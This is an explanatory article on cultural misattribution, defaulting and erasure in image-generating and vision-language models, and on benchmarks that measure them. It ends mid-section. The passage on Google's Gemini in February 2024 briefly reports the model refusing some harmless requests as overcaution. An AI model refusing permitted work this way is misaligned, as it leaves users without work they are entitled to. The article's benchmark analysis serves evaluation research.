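# Cultural misattribution and erasure in multimodal AI models, and how to test for them

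## What misattribution, defaulting and erasure are, and how image models work

Cultural misattribution, defaulting and erasure are failures of AI models that read or generate pictures. A vision-language model (VLM) takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. A text-to-image (T2I) model generates a picture from a written prompt. Both learn from large collections of pictures and text in which some cultures appear far more often than others, and both make systematic mistakes about the cultures that appear less often.

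In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) worked with 59 people from 19 countries to find out what goes wrong in generated pictures. One complaint was that a generator may draw canjeero, a Somali flatbread, as Ethiopian injera or chapati, which is a misattribution. A default appears when the prompt mentions no place. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) reports that the prompt "a photo of a kitchen" produced North American kitchens in three successive versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. One form of erasure reduces a country to a monument. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3, in Arabic, for a person doing sports in Egypt. The system expanded the request to describe a runner on the bank of the Nile with the pyramids in the background.

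### Telling the failures apart

Cultural misattribution means assigning an object, practice or scene to a culture it does not come from, or drawing one culture's elements when the prompt asked for another's. In *World in a Frame*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) showed ten vision-language models (VLMs) single dishes on a plain white background and asked for the name and country of each. Wrong answers often named a country on the right continent, and they tended to favour large, well-documented countries. Models frequently attributed African and Asian dishes to India or China, and European and North American ones to the United States. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026) reports that text-only models working with recipes gave the wrong country in 25 to 50% of cases when the prompt did not give the dish's origin, usually choosing another country in the same region.

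Testers sometimes have to decide what counts as the right answer. In *Pothen* (2026), a test on museum objects, three VLMs labelled one American butter pat European, Japanese and Chinese. Their labels followed the object's style, while the museum had recorded its maker.

A cultural default is the culture a model depicts or assumes when the prompt names none. A picture that shows the default can still be correct, as when a prompt for a kitchen produces a North American one. Some participants in the study by Kiden and colleagues accepted that a vague prompt needs some default, and objected only to its always being Western. The problem is that the same defaults recur, even across products. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) shows the same ones in four different generators, including a Western pub scene.

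Cultural erasure is the loss of a culture from a model's outputs, either by omission (it does not appear) or by simplification (it appears as a few fixed traits). Flattening is a form of simplification in which the model depicts a culture through the same narrow set of elements whatever the subject of the picture, and a test can measure it directly. Urman and colleagues distinguish flattening from stereotyping, which in their account also requires the few elements to be recognisable clichés.

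Each failure requires different evidence. A single picture with an agreed answer can establish a misattribution. Detecting a default requires repeated runs of a prompt without a geographic cue (words, or a flag or landmark in a picture, that point to a country or region), because any single image of a kitchen has to show some particular kind of kitchen. To find omission, a tester needs a batch of outputs and a list of the cultures that could have appeared in it. To find flattening, a tester needs many prompts about one culture on unrelated subjects. Pyramids behind athletes, lawyers and dentists, for example, are much stronger evidence of flattening than pyramids behind a tourist in Egypt.

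Accuracy on a recognition test therefore cannot rule out omission. Suppose a model sees 100 photographs of breakfasts from 50 countries and names the country correctly every time. Asked 100 times for a picture of "a breakfast", the same model could still produce bacon and eggs every time, leaving out nearly all of the 50 countries. Kiden and colleagues report a similar pattern in Google's Gemini, which almost invariably gave workshop participants who asked for a "standard breakfast" a North American one.

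One picture can also show more than one failure. In the study *Going PLACES* (2026), local testers in the Global South looked for faults in image generators. Testers in Punjab reported pictures that put the Taj Mahal in Delhi. The monument is in the wrong city, and it also represents India as a whole. Scorers have to decide beforehand whether such a picture counts as one failure or two.

### Measuring erasure in text models

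The split between omission and simplification comes from *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025), which took the idea of erasure from media studies and measured the two separately. It tested models that produce only text, but its test designs also apply to images.

To test for simplification, researchers had PaLM, a Google language model, describe 50 cities across the continents. They used five prompt templates and drew ten samples per prompt, which gave 2,500 descriptions. Three crowd workers read each description and decided by majority which of nine themes it contained, such as culture, history or economy. Of the ten cities whose descriptions most often contained the culture theme, eight were Western. Of the ten whose descriptions contained it least often, nine were in Africa or Asia. The order nearly reversed for the economy theme, with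 seven African and Asian cities in the top ten. Raters found the culture theme in 21.42% of descriptions of African cities and the economy theme in 19.96%.

Culture still came up slightly more often than the economy in descriptions of African cities, so the finding depends on the comparison with other continents. One of the five templates also explicitly asked for a few paragraphs about the city's culture. A model that mentioned culture only in response to that template would have done so in 20% of its descriptions, so the model may have volunteered very little about culture in African cities. Qadri and colleagues also acknowledge that the raters, eleven contractors in India, may not have known enough about all 50 cities to judge.

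The omission study asked PaLM 2, a later model, for travel advice with prompts such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?", using seven different interests. The researchers ran each prompt ten times in each of four settings, such as a chatbot and a tutor, and counted how often each of 22 world regions appeared in the 280 answers. Eight regions never appeared, including Western, Eastern and Central Africa. Another eight appeared in fewer than 10% of answers, while Southern Europe appeared in 48.9%.

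The counts also showed that some regions were represented narrowly. Every mention of Northern Europe was London, whereas Northern Africa appeared in only 2.9% of answers but was represented by five different cities. Southern Asia came up mainly when the user wanted a spiritual journey. A test that reports only how often a region appears therefore won't show how varied its representation is.

The absence of West Africa from all 280 answers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the questions may have contributed. Questions about art, museums and architecture favour cities with famous museums, and no cue mentioned food, music or landscape. The answers also came from only 28 distinct combinations of cue and setting, so they are not 280 independent observations.

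### What a claim of erasure has to specify

Counting absences doesn't show which absences matter. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine papers on erasure in language technology and finds that most only partly state which ones do. It defines erasure as the de-emphasis of a target in an object of analysis, compared with an alternative that the system's task allows and that would do less to reproduce an existing undesirable pattern. This definition has six components to specify, and the travel study shows how many of these a careful paper specifies.

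| Component | What the tester has to state | In the travel study of Qadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what disappears | Cultures, with cities and regions standing in for them |
| Object of analysis | Where the loss shows | The model's travel recommendations |
| Background conditions | The existing pattern that the output would repeat | Western media's portrayal of the global north as the home of culture |
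| Base knowledge | What the output should reflect | Not stated; probably knowledge of the world's cultures |
| Alternative | What a better output would be | Not stated; perhaps a minimum share of mentions |
| De-emphasis | How the output falls short of the alternative | The share of answers that name a region |

Liu and colleagues praise the study for its background conditions, which many papers describe only with a phrase such as "existing power structures". The missing alternative is the more common gap, and the more awkward one for a test of images. If 100 generated kitchens should not all be North American, the tester has to decide what mix to expect. The mix could follow world population, where the tool's users live, or the location of the person asking, and each choice gives the same model a different score. An earlier study of country names, by Schwöbel and colleagues in 2023, had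 this problem. It compared how likely a language model is to complete "I am from" with a given country against that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues could find no reason for preferring that baseline, and could not tell whether the study measured the erasure of countries or of the English speakers in them.

Liu and colleagues also describe a case in which they decline to claim erasure. A news article describes thieves in Edinburgh who posed as police officers and robbed foreign tourists. It identifies victims as Chilean and Chinese and the thieves as southern European, but a machine summary dropped every nationality. They could not identify a harmful pattern that the omission repeated, and they were not sure that including the nationalities would make the summary better. On this view, someone who measures an absence still has to argue that it is harmful.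 That seems right, and it applies equally to Micronesia's absence from a list of art cities.

Most of the work they reviewed looks for erasure in patterns across many outputs, but they suggest that one output may sometimes be enough. In workshops run by Kiden and colleagues, a Rohingya participant named his culture and accurately described what he wanted, but almost every AI platform he tried produced people with the wrong faces and the wrong things around them. Each picture is a misattribution, and together they amount to omission. The better alternative is clear in this case because he had asked for it.

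### How the two kinds of system work

A VLM joins a picture encoder to a language model. The encoder typically cuts the picture into patches of equal size and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the user's question and writes an answer. Developers usually take the encoder and the language model ready-made, and often leave both unchanged while they train the connecting layer (Manea and Libovický, 2025, *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey*). When a VLM misnames a flatbread, the encoder may have lost the visible difference between canjeero and injera, or the language model may have given the more common name to a bread that the encoder represented well.

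Visual question answering (VQA) means asking a model a question about a picture. Researchers in this field use it to test the model that answers or to describe pictures for scoring. Kim and colleagues tested the model by asking for a dish's country and checking the reply against the known answer. Urman and colleagues had a VLM write a detailed description of each generated picture, then counted the words that were distinctive of each country. When a VLM describes the pictures for scoring, its own cultural errors can affect the result.

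A text-to-image (T2I) system has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and an image generator, which is guided by those numbers. Many current generators start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture emerges. The prompt "a living room" doesn't specify the furniture, the windows or the view outside, so the generator fills them in with whatever its training made likely. Defaults are the visible result of this process.

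Commercial systems often use another language model to rewrite the user's prompt before the generator receives it. This step is known as prompt revision, and users usually cannot switch it off. The pyramids behind the Egyptian runner were already in the rewritten prompt, so a tester cannot tell from the final image alone which part of the system introduced an error.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

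Many tests avoid asking a question and compare lists of numbers directly. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or a picture, so that similar items get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two such lists *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, and dividing by it makes the result depend only on direction. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

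Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose pictures from the prompt "a kitchen" have an average embedding of (4, 3), which has length 5. Pictures from "a kitchen in North America" average (3, 4), also of length 5, and those from "a kitchen in Africa" average (0, 2), of length 2.

- With North America: (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- With Africa: (4×0 + 3×2) / (5×2) = 6/10 = 0.60

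The unspecified kitchen is much closer to the North American one. Papers often report the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. Here the distances are 0.04 and 0.40.

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) did this with Stable Diffusion's pictures of household objects in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. They computed the embeddings with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers that can be compared, and averaged them for North America, Asia and Africa. Pictures whose prompts named no place were typically closest to the North American average. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* repeated the comparison for kitchens, front doors and beds, with 50 pictures per prompt.

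The method is easy to run and needs no human judge, but both sides of the comparison come from the same generator, so it measures how close the default is to the model's own images of Africa rather than to real African kitchens. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, the images generated for Africa consistently showed stereotypes of poverty. A large distance from the default may therefore reflect that stereotype as much as the default itself, and the cosine doesn't show how much each contributes.

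### Likely causes and reported harms

Training data is the usual explanation for these errors. Where developers have released or described a language model's training text, it is often at least 90% English, according to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, though some newer models combine large shares of English and Chinese. Image collections lean towards Western countries, especially the United States. A model trained on a thousand pictures of injera for each one of canjeero is likely to guess injera. If most of its pictures of Egypt came from tourists, it will have learned to associate Egypt with pyramids.

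Evaluation also puts some pressure on models to ignore cultural differences. Manea and Libovický found that two-thirds of the 23 multilingual benchmarks they surveyed rely on translation, which rewards a model for giving the same answer in every language. This works for a picture of the Eiffel Tower but works poorly for "a typical home", since a German speaker and a speaker in sub-Saharan Africa would rightly picture different buildings.

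The explanation is plausible, but most of the support for it is indirect. Researchers mainly examine finished models and infer what the training data must have been like. A more direct test is to change the data and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Kim and colleagues came closer to this by training VLMs further on pictures that mix foods and settings from different countries. The models became more consistent and were misled less by the background. This shows that new training data can reduce such errors, but not that the original data caused them.

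The best-documented harms are those users report themselves. Kiden and colleagues had small groups from eight countries rate 312 generated pictures of their own cultures. The raters saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and found about half of those demeaning. Ugandan raters called 60% of their pictures demeaning, partly because even prompts for the capital, Kampala, produced images of rural poverty. These percentages are rough, because each group had only three or four members and agreement in some groups was no better than chance. In the workshops, people from minority cultures also needed more attempts than others to get a usable picture, and sometimes could not get one at all.

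Economic and social damage is so far only a prediction. One Ugandan evaluator feared that such pictures would put visitors off and hurt tourism. The Swiss group drew the opposite conclusion from its own results. It found every picture stereotyped but none demeaning, because the clichés matched the image that Switzerland sells to tourists. Neither group had figures on visitors. Qadri and colleagues expect language models to worsen the invisibility of some cultures in the media and to affect how people treat members of those cultures. They base this on the history of newspapers, film and television, and report no data on people who have read a model's output.

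## Choosing the cultures, the test items and the standard of correctness

Before running any model, an evaluator has to decide which groups count as cultures, where the questions and pictures will come from, and what makes an answer right. All three decisions affect the score, and a published accuracy figure seldom shows how much.

### The proxy for culture

No test measures culture directly. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) surveyed 90 papers on culture in text-only language models and found that none explicitly defined the term. The papers instead measured what the survey calls proxies. Demographic proxies specify a group of people, for example by country, language, religion, ethnicity or age, and semantic proxies specify an area of life, such as food, names or values. A set of photographs of Indonesian festivals uses both,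 with country as the demographic proxy and festivals as the semantic one.

Of the papers, 37 used region (usually country) as the demographic proxy, 35 used language, and 17 used the two together. Adilazuarda and colleagues point out that the choice of proxies follows Western debates about diversity, so caste rarely appears, although it matters a great deal in India.

Testers like to classify cultures by country because photographs, recipes and museum records often come with a country label. But that label hides cultural differences within the country. *MMAC* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test covering eight Asian countries, includes a question about which Mongolian group's robes have longer hems for the cold season. A model that can only recognise a robe as Mongolian can't answer it, and a test that only required naming the country wouldn't reveal this gap.

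Classifying cultures by language has the opposite weakness, because it merges places that share a language. *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), a test on 30 countries, therefore combines country and language into 39 pairs. It separates Mexico from Spain, although both use Spanish, and has separate sets for Indonesia in Indonesian, Javanese and Minangkabau. MMAC is less even. It represents India only through Hindi, one of 22 official languages, but includes all four official languages of Singapore, so Tamil appears only as a language of Singapore.

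A religious label suits items such as rites and religious buildings, but it groups people who may share little else. A Muslim wedding in Java and one in northern Nigeria share religious elements but differ in dress, food and music. An ethnic label can cover people whom a country label misses, like the Rohingya participant in the workshops of Kiden and colleagues. But few photographs come with an ethnic label, and people may disagree about who belongs to the group. A city label distinguishes Jakarta, for example, from the rest of Indonesia. Romero and colleagues note that their own country labels hide differences by city and age. But finer labels require many more items, and a large city still contains many ethnic and religious groups.

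The semantic proxy can matter just as much. *GIMMICK* (Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues) draws its questions from UNESCO's lists of intangible heritage, which cover crafts, rituals, performing arts and similar traditions. Commercial models answered 30% of its food questions correctly, but only 10% of those about festivals and 8% of those about rituals, so a test limited to food would have overstated their accuracy on the other two topics. *ValueGround* (2026) tests values instead of objects by asking models to match pictures to a country's values. Average accuracy across six models ranged from 58.1% for Mexico to 68.8% for the United States.

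### Foods, textiles and instruments that several nations claim

Many good test items belong to more than one country. Algeria, Mauritania, Morocco and Tunisia share one UNESCO entry for couscous, and Iran and Syria share one for making and playing the oud, a kind of lute. Indonesia and Malaysia both have traditions of batik, a cloth patterned with wax and dye. If the answer key lists only one country, a model that names another country with a valid claim loses the point.

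About 11% of the 728 heritage items in GIMMICK belong to more than one country. Schneider and colleagues repeated each of these items once for each country, so that every question had one correct answer, and this turned the 728 items into 982 questions. Since roughly 645 items belong to a single country, the 83 or so shared ones must account for about 337 questions, a third of the total. Widely shared traditions therefore count far more in the score than local ones. The wrong options come from the same region as the right one, so anyone who copies this design has to exclude the other countries that share the item from the wrong options.

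"Where is this from?" is also ambiguous, because it can mean where an item originated or where people commonly use it today. *WorldCuisines* (Winata, Hudi and colleagues, 2024), a test on dishes, defines its location task as predicting where a food "is commonly consumed and originated". For pizza, the two answers differ. It would be safer to record the place of origin, the places where people use the item today and the place where the photograph was taken in three separate fields, and to ask about one at a time. If the origin is disputed, the answer key can accept any of the claimants.

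*Pothen*, the test on museum objects, separately scores cases where nobody knows the answer. Where the museum had recorded a value, nine models together got 42.05% of the fields right. Where the museum had left the field empty, the test checked how the models handled the uncertainty, and they did so acceptably in 65.07% of cases. If the two scores were combined, a model could raise its result simply by being vague.

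### Where the items come from

Translating an existing English test is cheap, but it changes only the words. A question about a baseball game still tests knowledge of baseball in Swahili. Local experts write the questions for *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026), a video test, because translated datasets keep their Western pictures. Four large tests use other methods.

People from each place wrote the questions for CVQA. Romero and colleagues asked for fluent speakers who knew the local culture, and about 89% of the contributors had lived in the country for more than 16 years. Contributors chose the pictures, preferably their own photographs so that no model could have seen them in training. They wrote each question in the local language and in English, with one right answer and three plausible wrong ones, and a second person from the same group checked every entry. The questions are therefore close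 to what local people know and find worth asking. However, countries are hard to compare because some groups wrote simple questions, such as "what is the name of this food?", and others wrote questions that need deeper knowledge. A lower score for one country may only mean that its contributors wrote harder questions.

WorldCuisines contains more than a million questions built from 2,414 dishes. Winata and colleagues gathered the dishes and their pictures from Wikipedia and its media archive, wrote question templates in English, and had native speakers translate the templates into 30 languages and dialects. The larger of the two test sets has 60,000 questions, but each of its four tasks uses only about 500 pictures and repeats its questions about them in every language. The translations are useful for comparing languages, but they add no new dishes. The collection also leaves out any dish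 without its own page on English Wikipedia. Models trained on English text are least likely to know these dishes, so the test probably makes models look better than they are.

GIMMICK used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to draft its picture questions. Schneider and colleagues gave it the UNESCO description and pictures of each item and received 17,369 question-answer pairs. Automatic filters cut these to 9,900. Eighteen trained annotators from all six world regions then checked some of them in two rounds and kept 2,233. Using a model to draft the questions let a small team cover 144 countries. But the annotators could only reject questions, not add ones that GPT-4o had missed. GPT-4o also came first among the models tested. Having drafted the questions may have given it an advantage, though nothing shows that it did. Because governments nominate the items on UNESCO's lists, GIMMICK covers official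 heritage better than ordinary life.

MMAC has the narrowest coverage and the most controlled design. Teams in China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mongolia, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam wrote questions on nine themes, from food to transport. For each picture question, they also wrote a text version with the same answer options and made a spoken version, mostly with synthetic voices. One question shows West Lake and asks about the delicacies of the city where the lake is located. The text version names the lake instead of showing it. A model that gets only the text version right knows about Hangzhou's food but failed either to recognise the lake in the picture or to connect it with that knowledge.

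| Test | Who wrote the questions | Coverage | Results in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVQA, by Romero and colleagues | People from each culture | 30 countries, 31 languages, 10,374 questions | GPT-4o 75.4% in English; best open model 49.6% |
| WorldCuisines, by Winata and colleagues | Researchers, as templates that native speakers translated | 189 countries, 30 languages and dialects, 2,414 dishes | GPT-4o named 88% of dishes with answer options, 22% without |
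| GIMMICK, by Schneider and colleagues | GPT-4o, with people filtering | 144 countries, English only, 728 heritage items | Larger models about 90% at choosing the country; best model 25% on detailed picture questions |
| MMAC, by Zheng and colleagues | Expert teams in each country | 8 countries, 10 languages, 27,000 questions | Nearly all models below 80%, most below 50% |

The scores in the last column don't rank the tests by difficulty, since the models and question formats differ. GIMMICK shows how much the question format alone can change the results. When models chose a country from a list, regional differences were minimal. When they chose a world region, they did better on African, Arab and Latin American items than on Western ones. On open-ended questions about pictures, the order reversed, and the largest open models scored 24% for Western Europe and North America and 9% for sub-Saharan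 Africa. A tester who ran only the multiple-choice tasks could have reported no Western bias.

Wide coverage also leaves too few items to judge each country. GIMMICK has 73 heritage items for 40 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than two per country, and Schneider and colleagues advise against using it to judge individual countries. MMAC has 500 questions per country in each format, enough to show that models knew more about South Korea (64% on average) than about Mongolia.

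### What a nearly solved test can still show

Scores on the older tests have risen since publication, though less evenly than newer papers suggest. The main experiment in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* adds misleading flags and landmarks to pictures, but the supplement also reports scores for OpenAI's GPT-5. In WorldCuisines, GPT-5 scored 92.7% on naming dishes and 78.4% on identifying their location, both multiple-choice tasks. On CVQA, it scored 74.7% without being told the country.

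The supplement overstates the progress on CVQA by comparing the new figure with an earlier best of 48.7%, which was the score of an open model. Romero and colleagues had already reported 75.4% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's prompt named the country, but including the country changed the scores of six other models by less than three points. The two GPT models' scores suggest that GPT-5 was no better at CVQA than GPT-4o, which is from the previous generation. The gain on dish locations is also smaller than the supplement implies, because Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had already reached 71.5%.

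A newer result is much higher but covers only one country. In *JAMMEval*, Sugiura, Maeda and colleagues (2026) corrected seven Japanese tests, including the Japanese part of CVQA, and found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored above 90% on all of them. They warn that the collection may no longer distinguish between models stronger than this one. The corrections explain little of the rise on CVQA, since more than half of its Japanese questions needed no change and correcting the rest raised the average score across models by only 2.7 points. Japan is also among the best-documented countries in the set, so the result is weak evidence about performance on the questions from Mongolia or Brittany.

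A test in this position is still useful for smaller models. In *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026), open models with three to eight billion parameters scored about 44% to 50% on CVQA, so the test easily separates them from the leaders.

The remaining errors can also be informative. For the Japanese part of CVQA, Sugiura and colleagues found that many of Gemini 3 Pro's mistakes came from missing cultural knowledge. For example, the model counted two Hinoarashi, a Pokémon character, in a photograph of soft toys that showed only one. With 200 questions and more than 90% correct, fewer than 20 errors remain, so a tester can read them all.

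Removing the answer options makes an old test hard again. GPT-4o named 88.45% of the dishes in WorldCuisines when it could choose from a list, and 21.88% when it had to produce the name. Some of the drop comes from scoring, because a correct name with an unexpected spelling can count as wrong. Romero and colleagues avoided that problem in CVQA by giving the open model LLaVA each question without the answer options, then checking which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability. Its accuracy fell from 49.6% to 30%, close to the 25% that guessing would give.

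Another check is to ask the questions without the picture. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) did this with CulturalVQA, a test covering 11 countries. An early Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 39.78% without the picture and 60.92% with it. Two later Qwen models scored high even without it. If a model can answer "which sauce do people in this Korean photo eat with the dish?" from the words alone, the question tests what the model has read about Korea rather than what it can recognise.

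Zheng and colleagues instead checked whether models gave the right reasons for their correct answers. They asked models to explain each choice and had other language models compare the explanation with the facts that the question required. Commercial models contradicted or left out those facts when explaining between 5% and 20% of their correct answers. An omission doesn't prove that the model guessed, so the share of lucky answers may be lower. The researchers also broke hard questions into simple factual ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got at least one of the simple questions wrong in 62.1% of the English cases and answered them all correctly but failed to combine the facts in only 2.6%, so most failures came from gaps in knowledge.

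Harder tests still separate recent models. *MemeBench* (2026) tests whether models can explain memes that depend on cultural knowledge. Among 26 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 60.3%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 40.9% and Claude Opus 5 with 38.3%, while the weakest scored 0.4%. Part of the difficulty comes from the marking, which requires four elements in every explanation. Accepting any three raises Gemini's score to 73.5%. A model may also recognise every dish and garment in an image and still misread the occasion, but *VULCA-Bench* (2026), which uses art criticism, argues that more than 90% of the measures in existing cultural datasets concern what is visible rather than what it means.

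### Four standards of correctness

All of these tests assume that the tester knows the right answer. This is often reasonable for a photograph of a dish, but for a generated picture the tester has at least four standards to choose from.

Under the standard of factual origin, an output is correct if the object, person or practice comes from the place that the model names or the prompt requests. Its great advantage is that a third party can check the answer. Zheng and colleagues focused MMAC on verifiable facts, partly to avoid reinforcing stereotypes, and *Pothen* relies on museum records. The standard works badly where records are missing or disputed, and it can't be used to decide what a picture should show when the prompt mentions no culture.

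Under the standard of matching real-world frequency, things should appear in the pictures about as often as they do in life. Testers can use it to detect both defaults and exaggeration. If most people in Cairo work in ordinary offices, a set of pictures of Egyptian office workers should mostly show ordinary offices, and very few pyramids. Testers need figures on how common things are, and these often don't exist. The standard also gives small cultures almost no space, since a group of 100,000 people makes up only about 1/80,000 of the world's population.

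Equal representation gives every culture the same share. It protects small groups from omission and needs no statistics, only a list of cultures, so the result depends entirely on which cultures are listed. If countries are used as a proxy for cultures, Iceland gets as many pictures as India, and the Rohingya get none because they have no country of their own.

The last standard is whether people from the culture recognise the picture as right. CVQA comes close to this standard because its answers are based on what people in a place commonly know. The argument for using it is that outsiders often miss what an item means to the people who use it. Anthropologists call an account of behaviour from the outside "thin" and one that includes the people's own explanations "thick". Adilazuarda and colleagues expect that models will learn about cultures with little presence online mainly from thin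 descriptions by outsiders. A standard based on scraped captions would then repeat the outsiders' mistakes.

People from the same culture also disagree with each other, and some like the clichés, as the Swiss raters did in the study by Kiden and colleagues. Sugiura and colleagues rewrote questions whose answers varied from person to person so that each had a single answer. That is sensible in a test of knowledge, but in a test of whether a picture feels right, it would remove the disagreement that the tester needs to see.

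### One prompt under four standards

The standards conflict even on a simple prompt. Suppose a tester asks for "a wedding" 100 times. One generator draws 100 church weddings with a white dress. A second draws weddings in proportion to how many each country holds in a year. A third draws one wedding from each of 100 countries.

| Pictures of "a wedding" | Factual origin | Real-world frequency | Equal representation | Expectations of people from the culture |
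|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 church weddings with a white dress | No error, as the prompt names no place | Fails | Fails | A Catholic in Poland may be content; a Hindu in Nepal finds nothing familiar |
| In proportion to each country's weddings | No error | Passes | Fails, as India and China take a large share | Fijians may find no picture of a Fijian wedding |
| One from each of 100 countries | No error | Fails, as Iceland counts as much as India | Passes for the countries on the list | Depends on whether people in each country accept their one picture |

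No set of pictures meets every standard, and judging them by factual origin doesn't distinguish the three generators. For a prompt like this, the useful standards to choose from are frequency, equality and the expectations of the person asking.

Naming a place in the prompt changes how pictures are judged. Chapel ceremonies with a white dress are common in Japan, including among couples who are not Christian. For "a wedding in Japan", a picture of one matches real-world frequency, and many Japanese people would find it normal. A tester who considers only where the white dress comes from would mark it as a Western default. If the same tester rewarded only kimonos, a model could get full marks by drawing 100 brides in kimono, which would be flattening. Equal representation of countries does not apply here, because the prompt already names the country.

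### When a diversity standard meets a factual prompt

The image generator in Google's Gemini chatbot had this problem in February 2024. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 received pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for American senators of the 1800s produced pictures of women and people of colour, although no woman sat in the Senate until 1922. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

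Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in a blog post of 23 February 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. The tuning had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Raghavan described a separate fault: the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. He wrote that a prompt about a particular historical or cultural setting should produce an accurate picture.

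Google's aim was a reasonable response to the defaults that researchers had found in other generators. For "a football player" or "a wedding", showing a range of people would be an improvement by the standard of equal representation, and often by real-world frequency too. For the German army of 1943, factual origin should have come first because there is a historical record. A test needs both kinds of prompt. With only open prompts, it would have rewarded Google's tuning and missed the fault, and with only historical prompts, it would have favoured a generator that draws the same kind of person every time.

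An evaluator can guard against both by writing prompts in pairs, such as "a soldier" and "a German soldier in 1943", and noting, before seeing any pictures, which facts each prompt settles. Pictures for the first prompt should vary, while those for the second should vary only in details the historical record leaves open, such as age, rank or the weather.

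## Testing whether a model names the right culture in a picture

In the simplest recognition test, the tester shows a VLM a picture of one object and asks one question, such as "Which country does this dish come from?" The tester then reports the share of answers that match the key. To measure misattribution, the report also has to include which cultures the model named when it was wrong.

Suppose 100 pictures show dishes from five countries, 20 from each, and two models each name the right country for 70 of them. Model A gets 14 of the 20 right for every country and spreads its 30 errors evenly, so it names each country 20 times. The table below shows Model B's answers, with a row for each country the dishes come from and a column for each country the model named.

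| Dishes from | Bangladesh | Bhutan | India | Nepal | Sri Lanka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 13 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Bhutan | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Nepal | 0 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Sri Lanka | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Times named | 13 | 12 | 50 | 12 | 13 |

Model A is unreliable. Model B has misidentified 30 dishes from India's neighbours as Indian, so someone who learned about the region from it could think most South Asian food was Indian.

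Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix. The rows show how well the model recognises each country's dishes, with 60% for Bhutan and 100% for India. The columns show how often each answer is right. Model B answers "India" 50 times, two and a half times as often as it should, and is right 20 times. India's perfect score partly reflects this bias, since a model that answered "India" every time would also get all 20 Indian dishes right.

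Comparing the two opposite cells for a pair of countries shows whether the model confuses one with the other more often than the reverse. Model B labelled eight Bhutanese dishes Indian but no Indian dishes Bhutanese. If the dishes merely looked alike, the model should make errors in both directions.

Open-ended answers need two more columns, one for countries outside the test and one for refusals and "I don't know". *Polytropos* (2026), a test on museum objects, counts refusals and unknown answers as misses. That is fair when measuring accuracy, but a model that declines to guess hasn't assigned the object to the wrong culture. With few pictures per country, many cells will have counts too small to be reliable. Using more pictures from fewer countries is a better fix than merging countries into regions, which would hide all of Model B's errors.

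### Which countries receive the errors

The widest test of this kind uses Country211, a set of 21,100 photographs with 100 from each of 211 countries and territories. *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models* (Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) asked six VLMs to name the country in each photograph. Without answer options, the models were right 27.7% of the time on average. With options, the models were right 76.1% of the time when the wrong options were random countries, and 63.1% when the wrong options were neighbouring or culturally similar countries.

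On the open-ended test, the models did best on South Asia (49.1%), followed by East Asia (43.6%) and North America (41.9%). Western Europe scored 30.9%, and Central America and Central Africa scored below 12%, so the results don't follow a simple split between West and non-West. All six models named the United States, India and Brazil too often. They assigned many photographs from Africa and rural South America to India, and these errors span much greater distances than Model B's errors between neighbours.

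Results for museum objects also vary by region. In *Polytropos*, the predicted culture matched the museum's record for 80% of East Asian objects, 55% of European ones and 25% of those from the Americas. The 55-point gap between East Asia and the Americas (95% confidence interval 43 to 67) is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible cause is that models label objects by style, as *Pothen* found, and many American objects imitate European ones.

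One weakness of Country211 as a test of culture is that its labels come from the coordinates of the photograph, so a picture of a Mexican restaurant in Berlin would count as German. Kadiyala and colleagues accept that some of the photographs would be difficult even for a native. Buildings and writing in the local language helped the models most, so some correct answers may have come from reading a shop sign. Someone testing knowledge of objects should crop or mask any text. The study also reports that turning pictures sideways or removing their colour made no significant difference overall, but the test behind that claim contains an error, because it gives negative values for Cochran's Q, which can't fall below zero.

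### Pictures with no culture to name

An error table should also include pictures for which every cultural label is wrong. Yu, Chu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, in a small test of fire scenes. They asked nine models to identify the "cultural event or tradition" in 30 pictures of Western festivals, 37 of non-Western festivals and 10 of emergencies such as wildfires and burning buildings.

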